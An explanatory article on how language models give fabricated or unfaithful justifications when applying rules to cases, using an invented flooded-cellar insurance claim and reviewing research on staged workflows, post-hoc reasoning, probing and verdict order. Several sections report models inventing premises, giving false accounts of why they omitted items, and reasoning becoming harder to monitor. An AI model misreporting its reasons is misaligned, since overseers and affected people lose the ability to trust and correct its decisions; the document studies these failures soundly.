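# Separating facts, rules and judgement to reduce fabricated justifications by language models

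## What a fabricated justification is, and the three-step remedy

Many routine decisions involve applying written rules to one person's circumstances, such as deciding whether a household qualifies for a benefit or whether an insurer owes money for a flooded cellar. A language model can read the rules and the case file and return a verdict with reasons. Those reasons are a fabricated justification if they contain an invented fact, an invented or misused rule, or a conclusion that does not follow, even if the verdict is right. One proposed remedy is a staged workflow in which the model first extracts the facts, then cites the rules, and then draws the conclusion, each as a separate step.

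An invented insurance case shows the problem. Water damages a cellar on 1 March, and the owner files a claim 44 days later, on 14 April. The policy allows 30 days for filing, but days the claimant spends in hospital do not count. The owner was in hospital for 40 days, from 2 March to 10 April, so only 4 days count and the claim is on time. However, the policy excludes damage from groundwater, and an engineer reports that the water rose through the cellar floor, so the insurer owes nothing.

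Now suppose the insurer asks a model to give the verdict and its justification in a single step. The model rejects the claim "because it was late", since the damage occurred on 1 March, the claim arrived on 14 April, and the policy's limit is 30 days. The verdict, the dates and the limit are all correct, but the claim was not late. An owner who appeals with the hospital records will refute the only reason given and still be owed nothing. If the cause had been a burst pipe, which the policy covers, the same reasoning would have denied a valid claim. The model has reached a sound decision with an unsound "warrant", the term *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses for the stated support that links rules and evidence to a decision. That paper's illustration of a waived deadline inspired this case.

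### The three faults

Small changes to the rejection letter would produce each kind of fabrication. It would contain an invented fact if it stated that the owner left hospital on 10 March. Nothing in the file supports that date, but it would cut the stay to 9 days, leave 35 days that count, and make the claim late by correct arithmetic. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests legal agents (models that plan their work and call search tools) on Chinese law. It gives the example of a model writing that a couple divorced by agreement when the problem does not mention this.

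A model would be inventing a rule if it cited a clause requiring hospital patients to notify the insurer by telephone within a week, when the policy has no such clause. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a citation to Article 1300 of a civil code that has 1,260 articles. A misused rule is harder to spot because the source exists. The original letter misused a rule by applying the 30-day limit without the hospital exception, but the letter alone doesn't show whether the model missed the exception clause or the hospital dates in the file.

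The remaining fault is a conclusion that does not follow from the premises. In "Forty of the 44 days do not count, the limit is 30 days, and the claim is therefore late", both premises are true but the conclusion is false.

*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) bases its classification of model errors on lawyers' distinction between errors of fact and errors of law. It adds errors at the conclusion, including "right conclusion from false premises", which describes the cellar letter. Five models were given 175 multiple-choice questions on US civil procedure, along with the relevant law. The best, GPT-4o, chose the right option 73.7% of the time, but only 44.5% of its responses were both right and free of reasoning errors. GPT-4o also marked the responses. It caught about 87% of the errors that people had found in a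 sample, so the figures are approximate.

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 newer configurations, some of them running on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that on average 68% of correct answers came with at least one error of substantive law in the reasoning. The questions were hard, since the researchers kept a closed question only if six other models had each failed it on all four attempts. The 68% therefore shouldn't be read as the error rate in everyday work, but it does show that a correct answer from a better model is still not good evidence that its reasoning is correct.

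### How a model comes to write reasons

A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece from all the text so far, then the software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process. The text so far includes the model's own output, so once the model has written "rejected", reasons for rejection become more likely to follow than reasons for payment. This procedure does not, by itself, include a step that checks a date against the file.

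Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, either because the user asks for it or because training encouraged it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares it to a person thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, works out 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Writing out the steps often improves the answer because each step is a smaller problem than the whole.

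Such a chain may not show how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues vary the example to illustrate this risk. If the prompt includes a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, a model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. The reader sees what looks like a derivation with an addition error, but the answer came from the hint.

### Correct, plausible and faithful

A correct justification uses facts that are in the file and rules that exist and apply, and its conclusion follows from them. Anyone with the file and the policy can check this. A plausible justification is one people find convincing. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines a plausible explanation as one that is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding", and a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning of the model that gave it. Agarwal,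 Tanneru and Lakkaraju expect models to tend towards plausible explanations, because training on human writing and then on human feedback teaches models to produce what people find coherent.

The lateness letter is plausible to anyone who has not seen the hospital dates, but its reader cannot see whether it is faithful, because that depends on how the model reached its verdict. If the model looked no further than 44 days exceeding the 30-day deadline, the letter accurately reports bad reasoning, so it is faithful but incorrect. If the model rejected the claim because of some other cue, such as a general association between wet cellars and refused claims, and added the deadline afterwards as a reason, the letter is unfaithful as well as incorrect. A letter that cites groundwater is correct however the model reached its verdict, but it can also be unfaithful. If the model would have rejected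 a burst-pipe claim just as readily, groundwater did not produce the verdict.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness for this reason, and adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps its user make better decisions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers studying hallucination (invented content) also call output "faithful" when it stays true to the input. A summary of the cellar file could be faithful in that sense and reveal nothing about how the model reached its verdict.

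Barez and colleagues require a faithful account to disclose every critical cause of the answer. The conclusion must also depend on the stated steps, so that replacing one with its negation would change the result. They require soundness too, though they concede that a true record of a model's bad reasoning would be unsound. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) is more lenient about completeness. It treats a written explanation as a compressed version of the underlying process, so an explanation that omits an influential cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful. The disagreement is partly about how much compression a reader should accept. A rejection letter that cites groundwater but omits that the claim was filed on time is incomplete, but it doesn't mislead anyone about why the insurer refused. A letter that cites the deadline when some other cue determined the decision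 gives a false reason, which compression does not excuse.

### The three steps

In a staged workflow for the cellar case, the model first lists the facts without giving a verdict: the two dates, the hospital stay and the engineer's finding, each with its place in the file. A clerk or another program can then check each entry against the file, and would find no page supporting an invented discharge date. The model also records the hospital stay before it has written any verdict that the stay would count against.

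The model then cites the rules, ideally in the policy's own words: the 30-day limit, the hospital exception and the groundwater exclusion. An invented clause has no text to quote, and it is harder to apply a limit alone when its exception is set out next to it. This works much better if the model is given the text of the rules. *LEGO* (2026) criticises earlier structured legal prompting for guiding the procedure without grounding the reasoning in reliable retrieved sources, which left it open to hallucination.

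The extracted facts and cited rules form the case record, and the concluding step works from that. It splits the rules into conditions, judges each one met, not met or undecidable from the facts, and combines the judgements. *Chain of Logic* (2024) proposed a two-valued version of this, in which the model breaks a rule into statements, marks each true or false, and then explicitly puts the results back together. For the cellar, the working looks like this:

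| Condition for payment | Facts from the record | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The owner filed within 30 counted days | 44 days elapsed, 40 of them in hospital, so 44 − 40 = 4 count | Met |
| The damage had a cause other than groundwater | The engineer reports that water rose through the cellar floor | Not met |

Payment requires both conditions, so the insurer rejects the claim, citing groundwater. The argument for a separate concluding step is that it makes each inference small enough to inspect. Someone or something must still judge whether the engineer's description of water coming up through a floor fits the policy's word "groundwater", but separating the steps makes it clear where to look for that decision.

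Chain of thought alone does not make a workflow staged. If a model writes its reasoning and verdict in one response, that is still a single-step answer, regardless of how long the reasoning is or which comes first.

### The legal pattern behind it

Many of these designs borrow from IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion), a pattern that law schools teach for analysing a case. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023), in *LegalBench*, explain it with a company that sells mostly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. The issue is where the company has its principal place of business. The rule, from the US Supreme Court case *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, is that this is where the senior officers direct the company. The chief executive and the board work in California, so applying the rule leads to the conclusion that the principal place of business is California.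 IRAC has no letter for facts, but Kang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Perform Reasoning Using the IRAC Method in Analyzing Legal Scenarios*, put fact-gathering before the issue, because a lawyer needs the client's facts to identify the issue.

Researchers were using this pattern in prompts by 2022. Yu, Quartey and Schilder (2022), in *Legal Prompting*, gave a language model articles of Japanese law and asked whether a statement from the bar exam was true or false. Prompts that named IRAC-style steps did best, raising accuracy on the 2021 questions to 81.5% from a previous record of 70.4%. The results were less clear in their follow-up with GPT-3.5, *Exploring the Effectiveness of Prompt Engineering for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (Yu, Quartey and Schilder, 2023). On the 2021 questions, plain IRAC scored 75.3% and the instruction to think step by step scored 72.8%, a difference of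 two answers out of 81. On the 2022 questions, the step-by-step instruction did better, with 75.2% against 70.6%. The IRAC prompt did little more than name the four stages, and the sample output in the paper opens with "False" and then gives reasons that support "True".

In a study by Kang and colleagues, law students assessed ChatGPT's analyses of 40 scenarios under Malaysian and Australian law and found the reasoning well articulated in only two. When the researchers instead supplied complete reasoning written by people, with just the final answer missing, ChatGPT's average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) passed 0.86, against 0.49 when it had only the scenario and the question. The last step was therefore easy when people had already written a good record of the reasoning.

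IRAC has since become common in legal benchmarks and prompting methods, according to *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026). An IRAC prompt on its own now does little for accuracy. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on recent questions from the same Japanese exam. Each model's average accuracy with an IRAC prompt was within about 1.2 percentage points of its accuracy with a plain prompt, slightly higher for two models and slightly lower for the other two.

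Accuracy figures don't show whether a model's reasons improved. A staged workflow may reduce fabrication or only change how the answer looks. There is evidence that models often settle on an answer before they write their reasons, and Zhou and colleagues use the category "premature closure" for reasoning that only rationalises a conclusion reached too soon. Such a model could list the facts without the hospital stay, quote the 30-day limit without its exception, and conclude that the claim was late, all under the proper headings. An evaluation therefore has to measure separately whether more verdicts are right, whether more justifications are correct when checked against the file and the rules, and whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict. In the cellar case, the verdict was right from the start, so counting right verdicts would miss the improvement when the stated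 reason changed from lateness to groundwater.

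## Evidence that models decide before they give reasons

The model that wrote the lateness letter in the cellar case may have computed "reject" by the time it finished processing the file, and only then generated a reason to fit it. This is possible because a language model runs the whole prompt through all its layers before it produces the first word of output. An answer that is already fixed internally by then is a pre-committed answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses "post-hoc reasoning" for reasoning that comes after such an answer.

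When a model has already chosen an answer, the reasons it then gives can all be true if the case file supports that answer. Otherwise, the model drops the answer, distorts a premise or leaves a gap in the argument. A staged workflow is meant to interrupt this process by having the model complete the case record before it writes a verdict. But the model may still form a verdict earlier without writing it, and readers can't detect that from its output.

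Early evidence came from experiments that altered a model's prompt or its written reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. Turpin and colleagues (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023) showed that biased prompts could change a model's answer while its reasoning gave a convincing justification that never mentioned the bias. Lanham and colleagues (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023) added mistakes to the written reasoning or cut it short, and found that the final answer sometimes changed and sometimes did not.

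### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox and colleagues instead looked inside five instruction-tuned models (trained to follow instructions, but not to deliberate at length) with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism, whether a statement fits a set of ordering clues, whether a behaviour is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt gave four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

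The researchers first checked whether the answers depended on the reasoning. For each model on each task, they replaced the reasoning in 50 correct responses with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed.

They then built a probe, a simple test that predicts a model's answer from its internal state. At each layer, a model represents every token (a word or word fragment) as a long list of numbers called activations. For 500 training questions, the researchers recorded the activations at the colon after "step by step", the last token before the model writes any reasoning. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average to get a direction that points from "no" towards "yes". For each new question, they predicted the answer by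 measuring how closely the activations at the colon lined up with that direction. A successful prediction therefore had to rest on what the model had already computed from the prompt.

The measure of success was AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher on the probe than a randomly chosen "no" question. For example, three "yes" questions and two "no" questions make six pairs, and if the "yes" question scores higher in five, the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUC is 1 when the probe separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than guessing.

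On anachronisms and social behaviour, the AUC was at least 0.98 for every model. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on sport and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. These figures are for the best layer in each model, so they are probably slightly too high. They measure how well the answer the model would give could be predicted, whether or not that answer was correct.

Activations can predict a model's answer before the model has decided on it. For example, the word "iPhone" in a sentence about Iwo Jima predicts the answer to the anachronism question, so activations that only register the word could give a high AUC. To show that the direction affects the answer, one has to change the direction and see whether the answer changes.

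### Pushing the answer and reading the reasons

For this test, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed its activations towards the opposite answer while it wrote a new response. At every token after the prompt, they added α*w* to the activations at one layer, where *w* is the probe direction and α sets the strength and sign of the push.

Any large enough push will disrupt a model, and a model that can only guess will change its answer half the time on a yes-or-no question. To test whether disruption alone explained the changed answers, the researchers also made equally long pushes in random directions at right angles to *w*. Pushes along the probe direction changed more answers than the random pushes did for every model on every task. The gap was widest for the two largest models, mainly because random pushes affected them less.

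The reasons changed along with the answers, in ways that resemble two of the faults in the insurer's letters. GPT-5-mini, acting as a judge, answered two questions about each response whose answer had flipped from right to wrong: whether any premise was false, and whether the conclusion followed from the premises as stated. The two answers give four classes:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
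|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one premise false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

In one case of confabulation, the golfer Mya finished below Ada and Mel finished above Ada, and the question was whether "Ada finished first" was plausible. After a push towards "yes", the model wrote that Mel finishing above Ada "means Ada finished above Mel". Ada's victory follows from that premise, but the premise reverses the clue. This is the same fault as inventing an early hospital discharge to make the cellar claim late. In a case of non-entailment, the model correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, but then judged that statement implausible. The tasks involved no written rules, so the grid has no direct counterpart to a misused policy clause.

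"Hallucination" here covers only responses with both faults, which is narrower than the usual meaning. It was still the largest class. In a random sample of 200 classified responses, drawn to check the judge, 108 were labelled hallucinations, 47 confabulations and 40 non-entailments. The judge labelled the other five sound, which must be a mistake because every answer was wrong. On a second run, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. Hallucinations became more common as the push grew stronger, which suggests that some of them reflect general damage to the model's reasoning.

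The other two classes are more informative. A confabulating model must choose a falsehood that makes the later conclusion look supported, and Cox and colleagues take this as a sign that it can still reason. In the non-entailment cases, the answer changed while the written premises stayed correct, so the premises cannot have produced the new answer. However, the push continued through the words of the final answer and may have acted on them directly. Cox and colleagues accept this, and leave open whether they edited a prior commitment or only something closely tied to the answer. Their experiment also provides little evidence about how often models invent premises without such a push.

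The results differed for GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The probe did well only on anachronisms, where its AUC exceeded 0.9, and even there, pushing the model along the probe's direction had almost no effect. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models do more of their deciding during the written reasoning. That would be encouraging for a workflow that depends on written intermediate steps, but the evidence comes from one model and one method of pushing.

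### When the answer stops changing

Another way to find when a model decides is to interrupt its reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped reasoning models before the first sentence of their reasoning and after each sentence. Each time, they added a marker that ends the reasoning, supplied the opening of an answer, and recorded the model's answer. The answers form a trajectory, such as C, C, B, C, D, D, D. A brief change like the single B is probably noise, so the researchers also produced smoothed trajectories, in which a new answer counts only if it persists for several sentences.

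Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, changed its answer in only 32% of queries, averaged over four kinds of task. After the last change, it wrote about 760 more tokens (several hundred words) on average. The 32% appears to describe the smoothed trajectories, and the separate task results without smoothing give about 37%.

The average combines very different results across tasks. When Qwen3-4B chose a software tool from a list, its unsmoothed answer stayed the same throughout in 98% of cases, compared with 59% for multiple-choice questions and 19% for mathematics problems with numeric answers. GPT-OSS 20B, at its higher reasoning setting, kept its first answer on only 10% of the mathematics problems.

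A stable answer does not show that those 760 tokens are made-up justification. Suppose a claims clerk sees a wet cellar, suspects groundwater, and then reads the engineer's report, which confirms it. The clerk's answer never changed, but a different finding could have changed it, so it is proper to cite the report. A trajectory shows how the model's answer developed with the reasoning it actually wrote, but can't show what the answer would have been if a step had come out differently.

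It also misses changes in confidence, because Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable option for multiple-choice questions. If the probability of C rose from 40% to 95% over the course of the reasoning, the trajectory would be C throughout. Some of the later text does help. When the researchers used a probe on the activations to choose where to stop, they saved about 500 tokens per query but lost up to 2% in accuracy.

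Cox and colleagues found that deleting the models' reasoning on an anachronisms task changed between 2% and 14% of answers, depending on the model. Replacing it with slightly edited reasoning that implied the opposite answer changed between 52% and 78%. The models evidently did not need their reasoning on this task, but they often followed misleading reasoning when given it, so an answer reached early can still change.

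Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, offer a measure of whether an answer needs its reasoning. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the model gives its answer after the reasoning it wrote, and *p*₀ the probability that it gives the same answer when told not to reason. Then

Necessity = (log *p*₁ − log *p*₀) / −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₀)

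If *p*₁ and *p*₀ are both 0.9, the score is 0 and the reasoning made no difference. If *p*₁ is 0.9 and *p*₀ is 0.01, the score is about 0.96, so the answer depended heavily on the reasoning. To test the measure, Liu and colleagues trained a model on prompts that already contained the correct answer, followed by verified reasoning that leads to it. Such reasoning can be correct at every step without being faithful, because the model can produce the answer without using it.

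### How a strong first answer shapes the reasons

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found signs that a model doesn't survey the evidence evenly once it has an early answer. Confirmation bias is people's tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support what they already believe. Wan and colleagues defined a model's "belief" as the probabilities it gives the options of a multiple-choice question when it has to answer at once.

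They measured the strength of a belief by its entropy, which they scaled to run from 0, when one option has all the probability, to 1, when all options are equally likely. With four options, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of about 0.12, which counts as a strong belief. The belief can then act at two points, which a standard identity of probability separates:

P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

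Here Q is the question, B the belief, R the written reasoning and A the final answer. The first factor is the chance of writing that reasoning, and the second is the chance of drawing that answer from it.

The most detailed results are for Mistral-7B on commonsense questions. When its belief was strong, the model wrote shorter reasoning, with more support for the favoured option and less criticism of the others, and this reasoning more often supported its original answer. The quality of the reasoning also had less effect on the final answer when the belief was strong. These are correlations across questions, and questions that produce strong beliefs may differ in other ways too.

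Wan and colleagues also tested a situation closer to one workflow step handing its output to another. They gave one model reasoning written by a different model, choosing cases where the reasoning was sufficient but supported a different answer from the one the second model would have given without it. On the common-sense questions, OLMo2-7B followed Mistral's reasoning 78% of the time when its own belief was weak and 50% when it was strong. With the roles reversed, Mistral followed OLMo's reasoning 83% and 51% of the time. If a concluding step already favours "reject" before it receives the case record, it may likewise fail to follow a good record, which is one argument for isolated contexts.

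Some evidence supports establishing the facts first. On a set of yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, Wan and colleagues compared the benefit of chain of thought with and without the relevant facts in the prompt. For Mistral-7B, chain of thought added 3.5 percentage points without the facts and 7.4 with them. For Llama3-8B the gain rose from 2.6 to 5.7 points, but for OLMo2-7B it fell from 3.5 to 2.6. The facts were supplied with the questions, so the comparison doesn't show that a model could have extracted them itself, but it does suggest that models use written reasoning better when they don't also have to recall the facts.

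### False accounts of an omission

An insurer that distrusts the letter might ask the model why it ignored the hospital stay. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well models answer such questions. The researchers knew the true reason because they had planted it.

Researchers asked three reasoning models for 50 different lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein for the list of scientists. The researchers then inserted a first-person passage at the start of the model's private reasoning, giving a reason to leave that item out. Some passages gave a plausible reason, for instance that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others were extreme and declared a hatred of humans.

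The expected item appeared in more than 99% of lists without the inserted passage. With it, the two Qwen models included the item in 7% to 14% of lists, and DeepSeek-R1 included it in 26% when the reason was extreme and 44% when it was plausible. So written reasoning can change even a very stable answer, which counts against the view that chain of thought has no effect on what a model concludes. Staging could use this effect, since the model would also read an accurate case record before it concludes.

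The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. When the reason was plausible, Qwen3-235B acknowledged it 71% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 35% and Qwen3-8B 14%. When it was extreme, the rates were 18%, 5% and 1%. The models often gave a different reason that had not led to the omission, such as wanting a range of scientific fields.

A response counted as an acknowledgement only if it restated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own, so vaguer admissions counted as failures. The extreme reasons may also be a special case, since developers train models not to write hateful text. But two of the three models left out even the plausible, inoffensive reasons in most of their responses. When a model is asked to explain a decision, it generates new text, which need not depend on whatever caused the decision.

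Where an instruction appeared also affected the model's explanation. In a case study, Hao and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 to leave Abraham Lincoln out of a list of important American presidents. The model explained that the user had asked for the omission when the instruction was in the user's request, but cited selection criteria, such as a focus on territorial expansion, when it was in the model's private reasoning. It seems easier to get a model to report a cause that is in the visible input, though this is only one example.

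### Where early commitment is strongest

Across these experiments, early commitment is most common where the model can answer well without writing any reasoning. Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five main models that Cox and colleagues tested, shows the pattern clearly:

| Task | Correct without written reasoning | Correct with written reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
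| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The pattern has exceptions. Qwen 2.5 7B gained 12 points from written reasoning on anachronisms, yet the probe still predicted its answers perfectly. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing on logical deduction, but the probe's AUC there was only 0.69. The model got 62% right with or without written reasoning, so it may not have had a firm answer.

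The other studies support the same conclusion. In the trajectories that Datta and colleagues recorded, tool choices hardly ever changed, while answers to mathematics problems usually did. Wan and colleagues found that chain of thought helped all three models on algebra problems, by 13 to 28 points, but slightly lowered Mistral's accuracy on common-sense questions. Cox and colleagues suggest this happens because a model that is already confident wastes effort by deriving the answer again, and if it makes a mistake partway through, returning to its first answer will often be the better choice. Relying on the first answer works when it is right, but otherwise produces the faults in their grid.

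Applying rules to a case mixes both kinds of task. A model may well need to write out a calculation, such as subtracting 40 hospital days from 44, but it could associate a wet cellar with a refused claim while reading the file. If the pattern holds for such cases, the danger is greatest when a case looks familiar but contains an unusual fact, like the hospital stay. None of these experiments tested that directly, because none used written rules and a case file.

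Most of the models are also small. Cox and colleagues used models of up to 9 billion parameters in their main experiments, Wan and colleagues used models of 7 to 8 billion, and the largest model in Datta and colleagues' main comparison has 30 billion. Only Hao and colleagues tested much larger models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, and they studied the effect of planted reasoning, not when a model settles on an answer. Probing also requires access to a model's activations, which the developers of the leading commercial models do not give to outsiders.

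Those models are known to do more without visible reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that better pretraining improves the ability to reason without a written chain of thought. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute warns that several properties that allow people to oversee models are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems in the institute's tests with no written working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes.

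## Whether to put the verdict before or after the reasons

The easiest way to discourage a model from committing to a verdict before it has considered the reasons is to ask for the reasons first. In either order, the model still answers in a single step.

Order can matter because an ordinary language model writes from left to right, so whatever it writes first influences the rest. If Q is the question, R the reasons and V the verdict, the two orders split the probability of a response differently:

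Verdict first: P(V | Q) × P(R | Q, V)

Reasons first: P(R | Q) × P(V | Q, R)

If a model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, the two products would be equal and order would make no difference. In practice, a model that gives its verdict first must reach it without writing any steps. A model that gives its reasons first can write 44 − 40 = 4 and then use the 4, but it will also use a false hospital date if it writes one. Putting the verdict first protects it from mistakes in the written reasons, but the model may then write reasons to fit the verdict.

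Answering before reasoning can greatly reduce accuracy when the answer needs calculation. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) hid three or four numbers in a long passage of irrelevant text and asked models to combine them in a formula such as (X + Y) × Z. Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model, got 91.8% right when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it answered first.

### When the first verdict is not the last

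An early verdict doesn't always control the reasoning that follows. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt containing instructions to work through the situation, task, action and result, the model was right in all 20 trials. With the same instructions inside a 60-line prompt for an interview-coaching product, which also included an instruction to "lead with specifics", it was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another.

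In a separate manual test, the model's response began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, stated that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. The two prompts differed in much more than order, and Jo tested only one question, so the drop in accuracy may have other causes. The manual test still shows a practical problem, because someone who reads the whole response finds two contradictory verdicts, and a program that reads only the first line records the wrong one.

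In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models judge which of two responses was better. When the models opened with a verdict, Qwen3-4B ended with a different one in 5.5% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in none.

Software can force a language model acting as a judge to open with a verdict, by blocking every token except the permitted verdicts. Villuri and colleagues studied 924 pairs of responses on which Qwen3 judges would have started with something else, and showed each pair in both orders. The forced verdict favoured the same position both times in 89.7% of pairs, nearly always the first. When the judges could write before deciding, they favoured the same position both times in 47.5% of pairs. An insurer whose output form starts with a verdict field runs a similar risk, because the software will fill in the field whether or not the model has worked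 out an answer.

### The case for putting the conclusion first

In *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for the opposite order, with the verdict first. They point out that professionals often state a conclusion before defending it. Lawyers use CREAC (conclusion, rule, explanation, analysis, conclusion), and the US military uses BLUF (bottom line up front). Legal theory also distinguishes how someone arrives at an answer from how they defend it.

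Their prompt asks for four sections under headings. The model gives its answer, lists two or three key facts, explains how each fact supports the answer, and then writes a conclusion that ends with the line "My answer is: [Yes/No]". They tested this format on four open models of 12 to 14 billion parameters, using yes-or-no questions from four tasks. The table gives average accuracy across the models, in per cent:

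| Prompt | Financial news | Consumer contracts | Hearsay | Medical research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion first | 95.5 | 96.1 | 54.5 | 89.5 | 83.9 |
| Answer only | 94.3 | 93.9 | 49.5 | 86.1 | 80.9 |
| Chain of thought | 92.7 | 91.5 | 49.7 | 80.5 | 78.6 |
| Conclusion first, without its presentation instructions | 35.1 | 67.5 | 53.8 | 47.8 | 51.0 |

The conclusion-first prompt beat chain of thought on all four tasks. The hearsay task, which asks whether evidence falls under a US rule, is the closest of the four to applying a written rule to a case, but the models did little better than chance on it. It has only 94 questions, so the conclusion-first prompt's lead of about five points amounts to about five questions per model.

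The comparison also changes several things at once. The conclusion-first prompt adds headings, a list of facts and a fixed final line, and it asks for the answer at both the beginning and the end. The chain-of-thought prompt has no fixed answer line. Qian and colleagues tested the effect of removing parts of their prompt, but they did not test a version that kept all the sections and moved only the first answer. Removing the instruction to state the answer first and last lowered the score by 5.1 points, not much more than the 4.3 points lost by removing the request for domain terminology. Removing the instructions for a separate conclusion lowered it by 22.5 points.

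Without any of the presentation instructions, average accuracy fell to 51.0%, and on financial news to 35.1%. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would score about 50%. The models may have systematically chosen the wrong answer, or the scoring software may have marked many responses wrong because they contained no clear yes or no. Qian and colleagues don't explain, even in their appendix, how they extracted answers or scored unreadable ones. If they counted unreadable answers as wrong, part of the advantage over chain of thought could come from the fixed answer line.

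Their evidence on the quality of the justifications has a similar weakness. They scored each response on six measures, all of which correlated with correct answers (coefficients from 0.20 to 0.42). The strongest correlation was for a measure based on phrases such as "my answer is", which would correlate with accuracy automatically if unreadable answers counted as wrong. The other measures are also based on surface features. One gives full marks for a conclusion heading, another gives full marks for five or more domain terms, and a third gives credit for numbers and quotations. The letter that wrongly rejected the cellar claim as late could score well on all six if it had suitable headings and legal terms.

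Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a response can score well and still contain factual errors, and that a structured justification may make a wrong answer more convincing. Their results are a good reason to ask for a clear answer in a fixed place, but only weak evidence for putting it first.

### The same task in both orders

Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, made a more direct comparison. Three models received 500 real-world claims with the relevant evidence, and had to decide whether the evidence supported or refuted each claim. Each model gave a verdict and a short justification, in both orders:

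| Model | Verdict first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |

The differences are small and point in different directions. With 500 claims, chance alone can move a single score by 3 or 4 points either way, and Devasier ran each test only once. Qwen3-8B also had its thinking mode on, so it reasoned before replying in both conditions, and only the order of the verdict and reasons in its reply changed.

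Unlike the other two, LLaDA is a masked diffusion model, which doesn't have to write from left to right. It starts with a row of blanks as long as the whole output. At each step it predicts every blank, keeps the predictions it is most confident about, and leaves the rest blank. It can therefore settle a word at the end before one at the beginning.

On the hidden-number problems, Yu, Fu and colleagues found that LLaDA settled on the answer to a simple addition after about 10 of 256 steps, but took about 63 steps for (X + Y) × Z. Asking for the answer first lowered LLaDA's accuracy from 69.0% to 57.3%. This drop was much smaller than Qwen2.5-7B's because LLaDA could leave the answer blank while it filled in the working.

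In the fact-checking task, LLaDA's verdict settled within the first few steps, whether the prompt asked for the verdict or the reasons first. Its 89.0% score with reasons first therefore doesn't show that reasoning before deciding helped, even though the verdict came last in the text.

Devasier then kept LLaDA's verdict blank until the model had filled in a set share of the justification. Accuracy was 86.2% with no delay, 79.2% when the verdict was delayed until half the justification was done, and 71.9% when it was delayed until 90% was done. The model often had the right verdict early and then reversed it, because its justifications contained mistakes and each prediction depends on the text already filled in.

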